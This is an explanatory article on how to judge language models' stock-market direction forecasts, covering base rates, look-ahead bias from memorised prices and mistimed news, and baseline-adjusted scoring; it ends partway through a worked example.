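# How Reliably Language Models Forecast Market Direction

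## What a direction forecast is and what would make it reliable

A direction forecast is a statement that a price will rise or fall over a set period, or that a stock will beat or trail an index. Investors and brokers have long made such forecasts, and people now ask language models for them too. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue the text a user gives it. Some users ask a chatbot about a share they own, while others connect a model to a brokerage account and let it trade.

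A direction forecast is easy to mark because, once the period ends, the price has either gone up or it hasn't. The forecaster's hit rate is the share of its forecasts that were correct. A hit rate alone isn't enough to establish skill, because 55% could also come from luck, a rising market or a test in which the forecaster had access to the answers.

A direction forecast has to specify the asset, the direction, and the start and end times. "Nvidia looks strong" has no end time, so no later price can prove it wrong. If P₀ is the price at the start and P₁ the price at the end, the return is r = P₁/P₀ − 1, and a forecast of "up" is correct when r is above zero.

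### From prompt to trade

To get a forecast, a user gives a language model some text, called a prompt. It typically contains recent prices and headlines, and an instruction to answer with a single word, a probability or a score. The user also needs a rule for turning the answer into a forecast, such as counting any probability above 50% as "up". The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce "up" on one run and "down" on the next.

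An agent automates the remaining steps. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a trading agent as a program that puts prices, indicators and news into a prompt, gets orders from a language model, and sends them to a broker or a simulator. In Wang's benchmark, the agent runs after every fifth market close. Its prompt covers the state of the market, the agent's holdings and 56 large US stocks, with at most three recent headlines for each stock. The model outputs a list of purchases and sales, and a simulator fills them at the next morning's opening price and deducts costs.

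The model doesn't have to write in that exchange that a stock will rise, because buying the stock implies it. Wang therefore scores each purchase by the stock's return over the next 1, 5 and 20 trading days, minus the return of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

A correct forecast can also fail to produce a profitable trade. Suppose a stock closes at $100, good news arrives overnight, and the stock opens at $103 and closes at $102. A forecast of "up" made at the first close was correct, since the stock rose 2% by the next close, but an agent that bought at the open lost about 1% before trading costs.

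### Three targets

Published tests of direction forecasting measure different things, so their hit rates are not comparable. One target is whether an index such as the S&P 500 will close higher tomorrow than today. This gives one outcome per trading day, or about 250 a year.

Another is the direction of a single stock. Here a test can collect thousands of outcomes quickly, but they overlap, since most stocks tend to rise and fall together. A common way to write this is

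r(stock) = β × r(market) + e,

where β (beta) measures how strongly the stock moves with the market and e is the part that belongs to the company. On a day when the market jumps 3%, a forecaster who called 50 stocks "up" will look brilliant, having in effect made one correct call about the market.

The remaining target, whether a stock beats its index, removes most of that common movement but not all of it. A stock with a beta of 1.5 tends to beat the index when the index rises, so a forecaster who favours such stocks is still betting on the market.

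### Base rates

The base rate is how often the market rises, which is also the hit rate of somewho always forecasts "up". According to Crestmont Research's *Percentage Positive and Negative Days Across Various Periods* (2025), the S&P 500 rose on 53.7% of trading days from 1951 through 2024. A model that forecasts the index's daily direction correctly 53% of the time over a long period has therefore done slightly worse than always forecasting "up".

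The share of days on which the index rises varies widely around the long-run figure, especially in single years. It was 51.1% in the weak market of 1966 to 1982 and 54.0% in the strong market of 1983 to 1999, but 59.7% in 2019 and 43.0% in 2022. A forecaster with a 55% hit rate would have lost to "always up" in 2019. In 2022, the same hit rate would have beaten "always up" by 12 points but lost to "always down", though nobody knew in advance which of the two rules would do better that year.

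Base rates also depend on the horizon. A market with an upward drift rises in a larger share of months than of days, because the average gain grows in proportion to time while the typical swing around it grows only with the square root of time. The base rate for whether a stock beats its index can be far from 50%. If one stock in an equally weighted index of five gains 20% and the other four gain 1% each, the index gains 4.8% and four of the five stocks trail it. Someone who predicts that every stock will trail the index is then right 80% of the time without knowing anything about the companies.

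### Why public information is hard to profit from

The efficient-market hypothesis gives economists a general reason to expect hit rates close to the base rate. Suppose a company reports news at 4:05 p.m. that makes its shares worth 5% more. Anyone who understands the news can profit by buying below the new value, and their buying pushes the price up until it reaches that value. Someone who reads the report the next morning may understand it perfectly but can't use it to forecast the price's direction, because the price already reflects it. The next piece of news moves the price from there. To forecast a rise reliably, a model therefore has to detect that a company is doing better than its price implies, not just that it is doing well.

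Wang tested a simple version of this on headlines from 2026. The rule was to buy a stock for one day after a headline reported earnings above estimates or a raised outlook, and to sell it short (a bet on a fall) after a miss or a cut. Trading at the next open after publication, the rule lost 6.7 basis points (0.067%) per trade over 458 trades. Intraday prices were consistent with this, since the effect remaining an hour after a headline appeared was not measurably above zero. However, the test covered some of the world's most closely watched companies, and the rule only sorted headlines into good and bad.

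The counter-argument is that people will read long filings and call transcripts only if they can profit from it, so some profit has to remain for those who do, and prices may adjust slowly to complicated text. Language models make that reading much less work. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury describes finance students at the University of Texas at Austin who use language models to score hundreds of thousands of earnings-call transcripts for tone and for contradictions between management's prepared remarks and its answers to questions. Sury reports that the work yields real signal but gives no figures. When one group asked a model to predict Nvidia's share price directly, its predictions were nearly perfect for 2023 but poor on data from after the model's training.

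There is better data on forecasts of company results. For *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, Roberts (2026) asked the financial AI company Samaya to forecast third-quarter earnings per share or revenue for 50 large companies, at least a day before each one reported. Samaya's system, which relied on public filings, news reports and interview transcripts, was more accurate than the analysts' consensus for 40 of them. For Verizon, it forecast revenue of $34.52 billion and analysts expected $34.77 billion; the company reported $34.31 billion. Samaya's chief executive told Roberts that analysts tended to be more accurate on very big companies, which attract the most private research. That fits the idea that a forecaster is more likely to keep an advantage where fewer people are studying the company.

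The experiment covers a single earnings season, and its 50 results are not fully independent. If analysts were generally too cautious that quarter, any forecaster who leaned higher would have beaten them often. More importantly, Samaya forecast earnings and revenue rather than share prices. A share price responds to the gap between the result and what traders expected, which can differ from the published consensus, and to what management announces about the coming quarters. The experiment is good evidence that public text contains information that analysts' estimates miss, but finding out whether share prices miss it too would require comparing the forecasts with prices.

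### Why success on other questions need not carry over

AI systems have become very good at general forecasting. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest run by the online forecasting platform Metaculus, people and AI systems answer a weekly batch of topical questions (Metaculus, 2026). AI systems took the top two places in September 2026 (Agence France-Presse, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). No AI had won the Cup before, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). While the contest was still running, De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, judged AI systems close to top human performance in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), but compared such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

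*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) made a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters from Metaculus and a team of the ten best bots, and found little difference in their scores. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individual people still held the top four places in the summer 2026 ranking.

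Questions on Metaculus include how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter and whether a company will file for a stock-market listing by a given date. Forecasters do better on these by finding the relevant data, working out how often such events happen and reasoning carefully, all of which AI systems do quickly. The same work gives no advantage in forecasting a share price if other traders have already done it. Even if a model forecasts Tesla's deliveries correctly, the stock can fall because traders had hoped for more.

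ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a rough measure of how much harder it is to beat a market price than a human forecaster. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the standard prompt includes the going price or crowd estimate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, compared the entries with those prices instead of with people. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number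 of tests.

Part of that shortfall is unfair to the forecasters, since the scoring uses a market price ten days newer than the one in the prompt. Dominus therefore also calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the older price. It was 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where always answering "50%" scores 50. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is less than they would have scored by copying it.

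These are prices of bets on events, in markets far smaller than the stock market, so the result applies to stocks only by analogy. If anything, the analogy makes stock forecasting look easier than it is, because half of the benchmark's market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and tomorrow's move in the S&P 500 is almost never that close to certain. In November 2026, Alexander (2026) accepted in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, and said the thing to find out is how that success declines on other kinds. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reported that a start-up founder at a conference claimed to have beaten the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one that balances purchases against short sales to cancel out the market's own movement. Alexander believed the claim but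 allowed that the result could be luck, and a conference remark isn't enough evidence to tell whether it was.

### Terms for tests and returns

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | A test that replays past data as if the outcome were unknown | A researcher shows a model the headlines of March 3, 2022 and asks whether the index will rise on March 4. |
| Live test | A test that records each forecast before the outcome exists | A model's call on tomorrow's close goes into a time-stamped log tonight. |
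| Knowledge cutoff | The date after which a model's training data contains nothing | Anthropic gives July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so its training data holds no prices from 2026. |
| Regime | A stretch of time with a distinct market character | SPY lost 18.6% in the falling market of 2022 and gained 12.1% in the rising one of January to November 2026. |
| Volatility | The standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely prices swing | With a daily volatility of 1%, an index stays within about 1% of its average return on two days in three, if returns follow a bell curve. |
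| Exposure (beta) | The part of a return that comes from holding the market or a common style of stock | A portfolio with a market beta of 1.2 gains about 12% when the market gains 10%. |
| Alpha | The part of a return that exposures do not explain | If that portfolio gained 13%, about one percentage point was alpha. |
| Sharpe ratio | Average return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility | A portfolio that returns 12% a year while Treasury bills pay 4%, with a volatility of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. |

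The examples for exposure and alpha count returns above the risk-free rate, as analysts normally do.

### Three requirements

A reliable forecaster must first have a hit rate above the right baseline. For the S&P 500's daily direction, that baseline is the base rate of the days in the test, which is almost never 50%. A trader also needs to know the break-even hit rate, because a few large losses can outweigh many small gains. These comparisons are meaningless if look-ahead bias, the use of information from after the forecast date, has inflated the hit rate.

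The advantage also has to persist across market regimes. A rule that always predicts "up" would have done well in 2019, when the market rose, and badly in 2022, when it fell. A language model that leans towards optimistic answers would show the same pattern, and a test confined to a rising market could not reveal the bias.

Finally, there must be enough independent forecasts to rule out chance. Independence matters as much as the count, because 50 stock calls on one day may carry little more information than a single call on the market. Chance also affects the results because the models' answers vary from run to run. When Wang ran the same model twice over the same market, changing only the random seed, the two portfolios' returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst of the six models in 2026.

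## Keeping future knowledge out of the test

Future knowledge can enter a backtest in three main ways, all of which cause look-ahead bias. The language model may have been trained on text about the outcome, the test may give it news that came out after the price used for the trade, or the researcher, who usually knows the outcome, may pick stocks that later did well.

### What models remember about past prices

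A language model's training text includes the news of a given day along with later articles about how prices reacted. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives the example of Eastman Kodak. On July 28, 2020, the company announced a $765 million government loan for making drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, only the company's name, its ticker and the date July 29, 2020, and asked whether the share price went up or down. The model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". If a backtest includes the loan headline in the prompt and this model answers "up", nobody can tell whether it inferred the rise from the headline or remembered it.

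Wang measured this kind of memory with rta-bench-1, the trading-agent benchmark described earlier, by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows throughout 2022. The model received no prices or news, yet it named the correct direction 75% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53%, and a 22-point margin over that baseline would be extraordinary for a genuine forecaster.

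The model's guesses also ranked the stocks fairly well by how much they had moved. Their rank correlation with the actual moves was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.80. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the stocks in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) For moves after the model's knowledge cutoff in February 2026, the correlation was 0.25, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.55. This is consistent with the model having no information about those moves, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

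Memory varied a lot between models. For the same 2022 moves, the correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the test. Only Sonnet's correlation was clearly above zero. Testers therefore have to check for memory in the specific model they are using.

Remembering a period doesn't always improve a model's forecasts, however. Wang also gave GPT-5.6 Luna market data and asked for 20-day forecasts, once with the companies' names and once without. The forecasts separated rises from falls slightly less well with the names, which should have helped a model that drew on its memory. Wang cautions that the same may not hold for other questions, and Gao and colleagues found that Llama did draw on memory when they asked it about headlines.

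### News that arrives too early

Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date. Suppose a stock closes at $100 on Tuesday at 4:00 p.m., the company reports excellent earnings at 4:05, and the stock opens on Wednesday at $104 and stays there. A backtest that dates the headline Tuesday will assume a purchase at Tuesday's close of $100 and record a 4% gain. A trader who read the headline at 4:05 and bought at Wednesday's open would have paid $104 and gained nothing.

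Wang's rule of buying on good headlines and shorting on bad ones shows how much this matters. When Wang matched headlines to prices by date and traded from close to close, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade over 444 trades. On the same 2026 data, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade when it traded at the next open after publication.

The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market had closed. Trades on them earned 103.0 basis points each under the date-matching method and lost 8.3 under the realistic one. Multiplied by 178, the 103.0-point gain exceeds the rule's total apparent profit, so the other trades must have lost money overall.

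Earnings reports are especially exposed because companies often release them in the evening. Of the headlines with new earnings facts, 39% came out after the close, compared with 1% of those about analysts' ratings. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna sort headlines into eleven types and mark each as good or bad for the stock, giving 22 combinations. When headlines were matched to returns by date, five combinations appeared to predict the next day's return relative to the index, with a t-statistic of at least 2. (A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers conventionally treat values above about 2 as unlikely to be chance.) When headlines were matched by publication time, none of the 22 reached that level.

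A little predictive power remained after this correction. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores for the tone of headlines had a rank correlation of 0.050 with the next day's returns under date matching and 0.021 under publication timing, with a t-statistic of 2.5. But 82% of the top-ranked stocks dropped out of that group each day, so a trading cost of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have eliminated the gain.

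Showing a model news too early distorts a test most when the test also uses a price from before the news came out. In another experiment, Wang let two models see the evening's headlines before deciding but still filled their orders at the next open, and their decisions did not improve. A test that scores direction forecasts from one close to the next lacks the protection of that later price. If it shows the model Tuesday evening's news and asks whether Wednesday's close will be higher than Tuesday's, the prompt already reveals part of the price change the model is supposed to forecast.

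Other inputs can also leak future information if they describe events from before the simulated trade in a version written after it. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions revised financial statements, corrected news stories, and notes that an agent wrote to its memory after the trade date.

Wang's look-ahead check tests for such leaks by replaying an agent's recorded answers on copies of the market in which every price and headline after a chosen day is random. Everything the agent saw up to that day should stay the same, and any difference means later data reached the prompt.

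The choice of day mattered. Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs. With cuts at fixed points in each period, the check missed three of the four kinds in every 2026 run, because those leaks lasted a single day and no cut fell on a day when the agent made a decision. When Wang moved the cuts to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks. Such a check covers the data a test feeds to the model, but it can't detect information already in the model.

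### Stocks picked with hindsight

A researcher who tests a forecaster on today's best-known companies has chosen companies already known to have succeeded. The 56 companies in Wang's benchmark are the large ones of 2026. An equal investment in each returned 40.1% in 2020, while the index fund SPY returned 17.2%. In 2022 they lost 12.4% and SPY lost 18.6%. The advantage disappeared in 2026, when the list was almost up to date, with the stocks gaining 11.4% and SPY 12.1%.

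This affects hit rates as well as returns. If most stocks on a list went on to beat the index, a forecaster who predicts that all of them will beat it will look skilful. In Wang's benchmark, the stocks that agents bought were ahead of SPY by an average of 1.01% twenty trading days later, but the stocks they sold were also ahead, by 0.94%. Scoring only the purchases would have made the agents look good at picking stocks, when nearly all of the gain came from which stocks were on the list.

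The full remedy is to rebuild the list as it stood on each date, including companies that later shrank, merged or went bankrupt. An easier one is to compare each choice with a random stock from the same list, as Wang did, since the random stock has the same advantage from hindsight.

Some selection is harder to spot than a list of famous companies. Xu and colleagues point to FinCon, a trading system whose developers included a stock only if it had more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have known at the start of the test which companies would get that much coverage. Xu and colleagues also found that the paper on CryptoTrade, a cryptocurrency agent, justified its choice of coins with market values from June 2024, although some of its main test periods were in 2023.

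### Hiding names and dates

A simple defence against memory is to disguise the data so that the model can't recognise it. The "blind" version of Wang's benchmark replaces stock names with codes such as S01 and S02, replaces dates with day numbers, and starts all prices at 100. It also removes company names, well-known executives and products from the headlines. Across 43 pairs of runs that differed only in this respect, the runs with real names returned 1.3 percentage points more on average. They also had a higher market beta in 38 of the 43 pairs, so the agents that saw real names were mostly just holding more stock.

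The method can still leave clues to the period, since a market that loses a third of its value in 23 trading days and then recovers within months looks like 2020 whatever its labels. Hiding details can also remove information that the model needs for legitimate analysis. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues which found that this loss can be worse than the look-ahead bias, particularly when both names and numbers are hidden.

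Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, directly checked whether hiding the date had worked. The study gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, about 175,000 releases of economic data from 1996 to 2024. Each prompt contained the currency, the name of the statistic, the new figure, the previous one and the consensus forecast, but no date. The model judged whether each release would strengthen or weaken the currency. A strategy that each month bought the two currencies with the best balance of judgments and sold the two with the worst had a Sharpe ratio above 0.7 over many of the windows tested.

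Almost all of that period falls within GPT-4o's training data, so Izadyar showed the model the same releases again and asked it to guess the year. Averaged across the years, 5.7% of its guesses were correct, compared with about 3.4% for random guessing among the 29 years. Since the model could barely tell when the figures came from, it seems unlikely that it was recalling what the currency did next.

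Researchers can also ask the model a question whose answer it is less likely to have memorised. Sury argues that a model can use memorised outcomes to answer whether a share will rise, but works mainly from the text when asked whether two passages of an earnings call contradict each other. The researcher can then test whether the contradictions predict returns. Sury concedes that some contamination remains, because the model has also read commentary on whether the managers turned out to be right. The risk is probably greatest for large companies, which attract the most commentary.

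### Testing only after the cutoff

Testing a model only on dates after its training data ends rules out memorized outcomes, provided that the stated cutoff is correct, which outsiders usually can't verify. But this restriction leaves little data to test on. Three of Wang's six models had cutoffs in 2026, so only part of that year could be used to test them, and the test period has to start over with each new version of a model.

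Some predictive power has remained in this test. Gao and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B label headlines as good, neutral or bad for a stock, scored as +1, 0 and −1. They counted headlines from after 4:00 p.m. as the next day's news so that evening announcements would not enter the data early. On 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, when the model could have known the outcome, a one-point increase in the score was associated with a 0.21% higher next-day return. On 7,568 headlines from 2024, after the model's cutoff, the same increase was associated with a 0.436% higher return, with a t-statistic of 6.47.

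This is much more encouraging than Wang's results for headlines, but the two tests differ in important ways. Gao and colleagues' main sample covers 1,587 companies, while Wang used 56 of the largest, whose prices react fastest to news. Wang also measured returns from the next market open, after the overnight reaction, and subtracted trading costs.

Other systems have done far worse after the cutoff. According to Sury, the 2025 paper *Profit Mirage* found that the best-performing financial agents lost at least half their performance when tested on dates after their training data ended. The agents may well have been relying on memory in the earlier tests, but the drop doesn't prove it, because the later tests also covered a different period.

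A forecaster with no memory can show the same drop in accuracy. Always predicting "up" for the S&P 500 would have given a hit rate almost 17 points lower in 2022 than in 2019. If a language model with a 2021 cutoff had made those predictions, a tester might have attributed the drop to memorisation.

The result from Gao and colleagues shows the same problem in reverse. Their signal was twice as strong after the cutoff, which a lack of knowledge about the outcomes would not explain. The companies, the news or the market probably differed in 2024 from the previous twelve years. To isolate the effect of memory, a test has to use the same dates and compare forecasts made with and without knowledge of what followed.

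### Models trained on text up to a fixed date

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison possible in *DATEDGPT* by training twelve models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and learned from about 100 billion tokens of web text. They filtered the text by the date a crawler collected each page. Because a page can't be newer than its collection date, mistakes about its age don't let text from after the cutoff into the training data.

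Training the models to follow instructions could also introduce future knowledge, because existing collections of example answers were written by people who know about later events or by models trained on text about them. Yan and colleagues had another model write new questions and answers from each year's documents, and a program rejected any that used words not in the source document, other than pronouns, conjunctions and similar connecting words. To check the result, they measured how well each model predicted the text of company headlines from successive quarters. The predictions began to worsen steadily around the cutoff, as expected for a model that hasn't been trained on later text.

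The models then labelled 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, neutral or bad. In the clean test, the model from the previous year labelled each year's headlines. In the contaminated test, the 2024 model labelled all of them. The results for the instruction-trained models were as follows.

| Measure | Clean test | Contaminated test |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in next-day return when the signal rises by one standard deviation | 28.3 basis points | 33.0 basis points |
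| Sharpe ratio from buying "good" stocks and shorting "bad" ones | 3.20 | 3.65 |

When the models had no knowledge of the future, the signal kept about 86% of its strength. With a larger family of 4-billion-parameter dated models in the same study, it kept about 90%, falling from 32.7 to 29.6 basis points. Roy and colleagues describe similar earlier work by He and colleagues, who compared dated models with a much larger conventional one on financial news and concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in that setting.

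Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, which sounds as if memory were responsible for almost the whole effect. They obtained it by splitting the contaminated signal into two parts, the clean signal and the difference between the two, and estimating how well each part predicted returns:

return = β₁ × clean signal + β₂ × (contaminated signal − clean signal) + other terms.

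They read a positive β₂ as evidence of future knowledge, but β₂ would also be positive if neither model knew the future and the two misread different headlines, because the second model's reading would still add information. The gap of 4.7 basis points between the two tests is therefore a better guide to the size of the bias. That gap may still partly reflect better general language ability, since the 2024 model scored slightly higher than the earlier ones on general language tests.

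A Sharpe ratio of 3.20 is very high, but it doesn't show what an investor could earn, because the paper mentions no trading costs and the portfolio is formed anew every day. The models are also tiny by current standards. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 2024 model answered 23.7% of questions correctly, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The experiment is good evidence that reading headlines has some value without future knowledge, but it can't establish how much of a leading model's backtest performance comes from memory. Measuring that the same way would require training a leading model many times.

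Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, propose a cheaper substitute. They leave the large model as it is and adjust its scores for each possible next token:

adjusted score = L + α × (k − f).

Here L is the large model's score, k is the score from a small model trained on the text to keep, f is the score from a small model trained on the text to forget, and α sets the strength of the correction. If a token is likely only for a model trained on the later text, f exceeds k and the correction makes the token less likely.

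The method sharply reduced a 27-billion-parameter model's recall of company mergers while leaving its general performance almost unchanged. It also changed which airline stocks the model recommended. But Merchant and Levy did not test whether forecasts made this way predict returns. They also found that the correction can go wrong when the small models format their answers differently from the large one.

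### Tests for memorised content

Instead of removing memory, a tester can measure it and see whether the forecasts are better where there is more of it. Gao and colleagues do this with a statistic they call Lookahead Propensity, or LAP. They give the model a company's name, ticker and a date, ask whether the share price went up or down, and allow the answer "unknown". They then read off the probability that the model assigns to each answer:

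LAP = P(up) + P(down).

A LAP near 1 means the model gives a direction, and a LAP near 0 means it answers that it doesn't know. About 23% of the cases from headlines up to 2023 had a LAP of at least 0.95, and the average reached roughly 0.88 in 2020, the year of the pandemic crash. In 2024, after the cutoff, none of the 7,806 cases had a LAP above 0.0001.

These recollections contained real information. The model's leaning towards "up" or "down", with no headline to go on, predicted returns with a t-statistic of 3.53, and it did so only where LAP was high. To find out whether such memories affected the reading of headlines, Gao and colleagues estimated

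return = a × S + b × LAP + c × (S × LAP) + other terms,

where S is the headline score of +1, 0 or −1. If memory plays no part, c should be zero. They found that a was 0.141 and c was 0.162, with a t-statistic of 3.64 for c. A step up in the headline score therefore went with a return 0.141% higher where the model remembered nothing and 0.303% higher where it was sure that it knew the outcome. Compared with the overall figure of 0.21%, about two-thirds of the signal remained once LAP was zero.

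Part of the difference may have a cause other than memory. LAP was highest in heavily reported periods such as 2020, when prices moved more than usual, so a correct reading of a headline would have coincided with a larger return anyway. The post-cutoff data can't settle this. The extra effect of LAP was not statistically significant in 2024, but LAP hardly varied from zero that year, so the test had little chance of detecting one. Gao and colleagues present the test as a way to detect contamination, not to measure its exact size.

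Memory also differs between tasks. When the same model predicted companies' capital spending from earnings calls, 96.3% of the cases up to the cutoff had a LAP below 0.2, and memory added proportionally less to these forecasts than to those of share prices.

Izadyar ran three further tests on the currency forecasts. One compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ends in September 2021, two years before GPT-4o's. If the results came from memory, the two models' scores should have diverged during those two years. The scores remained highly correlated, and a regression found no significant change in the difference between them. Izadyar acknowledges that two years may be too short to reveal a small effect. The regression also compared the models' average scores, not their accuracy, so it would miss memories that raised some scores and lowered others.

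In another test, researchers asked GPT-4o for the historical correlation between inflation or unemployment and each currency's return in the following month, repeating the question 1,000 times for each pair. The answers varied widely and their averages missed the true values, so the model could not recite the relationships that would have helped it forecast. But Xu and colleagues point out that failing to draw out a memory doesn't prove the memory is absent, since a different question might have succeeded.

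Izadyar's most convincing test built a portfolio solely from GPT-4o's recall of past currency moves. For each month, the portfolio bought the currencies that GPT-4o recalled as having risen that month and sold the others. This "pure hindsight portfolio" had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91. It did well between 2008 and 2023, and best during the 2008 financial crisis. It was roughly flat after the cutoff and in the years before 2008, which the model's training data probably covered less.

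If the forecasting strategy had relied on the same memories, the two sets of returns should have risen and fallen together. Instead, they had a slight negative correlation, and after Izadyar adjusted for this, the strategy still had a risk-adjusted return of 0.75 to 0.85 on a scale comparable to the Sharpe ratio. This is good evidence that the strategy didn't rely on recalling monthly outcomes, but the model could still have used hindsight in a subtler way, by judging a release from 1998 using economic research published decades later.

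Tests for memory can also fail outright. Membership inference uses a model's token probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. Roy and colleagues combined five such methods to filter out contaminated stock forecasts from seven models, and in March 2026 reported that the filter raised the Sharpe ratio by 49%, to 4.11. They later withdrew the result. They had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own, and had treated test dates about three weeks apart as consecutive trading days, which inflated every Sharpe ratio by a factor of about 4.5.

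The memory scores were also misleading. The raw scores seemed to identify which models had a given date in their training data, reaching up to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But some models produce higher numbers than others on any text. After Roy and colleagues adjusted for that, the result fell to between 0.487 and 0.537. Leaving out the weakest model improved the portfolio more than any of the memory filters did.

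### What published studies leave out

To see how far published work deals with these problems, Xu and colleagues checked each of 18 papers on language models in trading, most of them presenting trading systems, against six threats to its conclusions. For each threat, they recorded whether the paper documented the necessary safeguards fully, partly or not at all. Not every threat applied to every paper, so the totals differ.

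| Threat | Papers it applied to | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information arriving before its time | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| The model's memory of the test period | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of stocks or other assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Choice of settings, and variation between runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |

The sixth threat was that results might hold in only one kind of market. Only four papers met the minimum standard, which was to report results separately for different periods.

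The largest gap was in reporting whether models could have known the test period from memory. Eleven of the 16 papers gave no relevant information, and none covered every model and period it used. Most papers explained how they chose assets or acknowledged a limitation in the choice, but Xu and colleagues found none that reconstructed which stocks had been available at the time or dealt with companies that later disappeared.

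Choosing settings based on test results also lets future knowledge into the test. FinMem chose its trading system's risk setting by checking which one earned the highest return during the test period. It also repeated its trials five times and ran a statistical test, but repeating trials doesn't remove the advantage of having picked the best setting after seeing the results. None of the papers corrected for the number of settings tried.

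Xu and colleagues chose the 18 papers to represent different designs, so the counts can't be read as rates for the whole field. They judged what the papers reported and did not rerun any systems. When a safeguard is missing, readers can't tell how much of the reported return depended on knowing the future, though the result may still be correct.

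## Scoring direction forecasts against the right baseline

Even when a test is free of future knowledge, its hit rate needs a baseline. The 50% baseline that many people use, by analogy with a coin toss, is correct only if the market rises exactly half the time or the forecaster says "up" exactly half the time, and usually neither is true.

### The chance hit rate

Suppose the market rises on 54% of days and a model says "up" on 80% of days, chosen at random. A rise and an "up" forecast will coincide on 0.54 × 0.80 = 43.2% of days, and a fall and a "down" forecast on 0.46 × 0.20 = 9.2%. The model is therefore right 52.4% of the time by luck. In general, the chance hit rate is

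P* = (share of rises × share of "up" forecasts) + (share of falls × share of "down" forecasts).

Over ten years of daily forecasts, the standard error of a hit rate is about one point, so the extra 2.4 points would make this random forecaster appear to beat a coin flip by more than two standard errors.

The same formula applies to forecasts that a stock will beat or trail its index. If 40% of stocks beat the index and a model randomly picks 30% of them as winners, it will be right 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 54% of the time.

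A forecaster's chance hit rate, P*, is highest when it always predicts the more common direction, and it then equals the base rate. A model can therefore beat its own P* and still be right less often than "always up". If it predicts "up" on half of all days, its P* is 50%, and a hit rate of 53% suggests that its forecasts contain some information, even though "always up" would have been right on 54% of days. Such a model may still be useful for deciding when to hold less stock.

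An evaluator should calculate P* separately for each asset. Suppose one stock rises on 60% of days and another on 40%, and a model always predicts "up" for the first and "down" for the second. Its hit rate is 60%. If the two stocks are pooled, rises and "up" forecasts each make up half the total, so P* is 50% and the model seems to have a 10-point advantage. If P* is calculated separately, it is 60% for each stock and the advantage is zero. A model that has memorized which companies did well could produce this pattern.

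### The Pesaran–Timmermann test

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, turned the gap between the hit rate and P* into a statistical test. The documentation of statsmodels, a statistics library for the Python programming language, gives a formula that simplifies to

S = (H − P*) × √n ÷ (2 × √(u(1 − u) × s(1 − s))),

where H is the hit rate, n the number of forecasts, u the share of rises and s the share of "up" forecasts. If the forecasts have no relation to the outcomes, S follows a standard bell curve in large samples, so a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 turns up only about 5% of the time.

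Here is a made-up record of 1,000 days with the same shares as before.

| | Market rose | Market fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model said "up" | 445 | 355 | 800 |
| Model said "down" | 95 | 105 | 200 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

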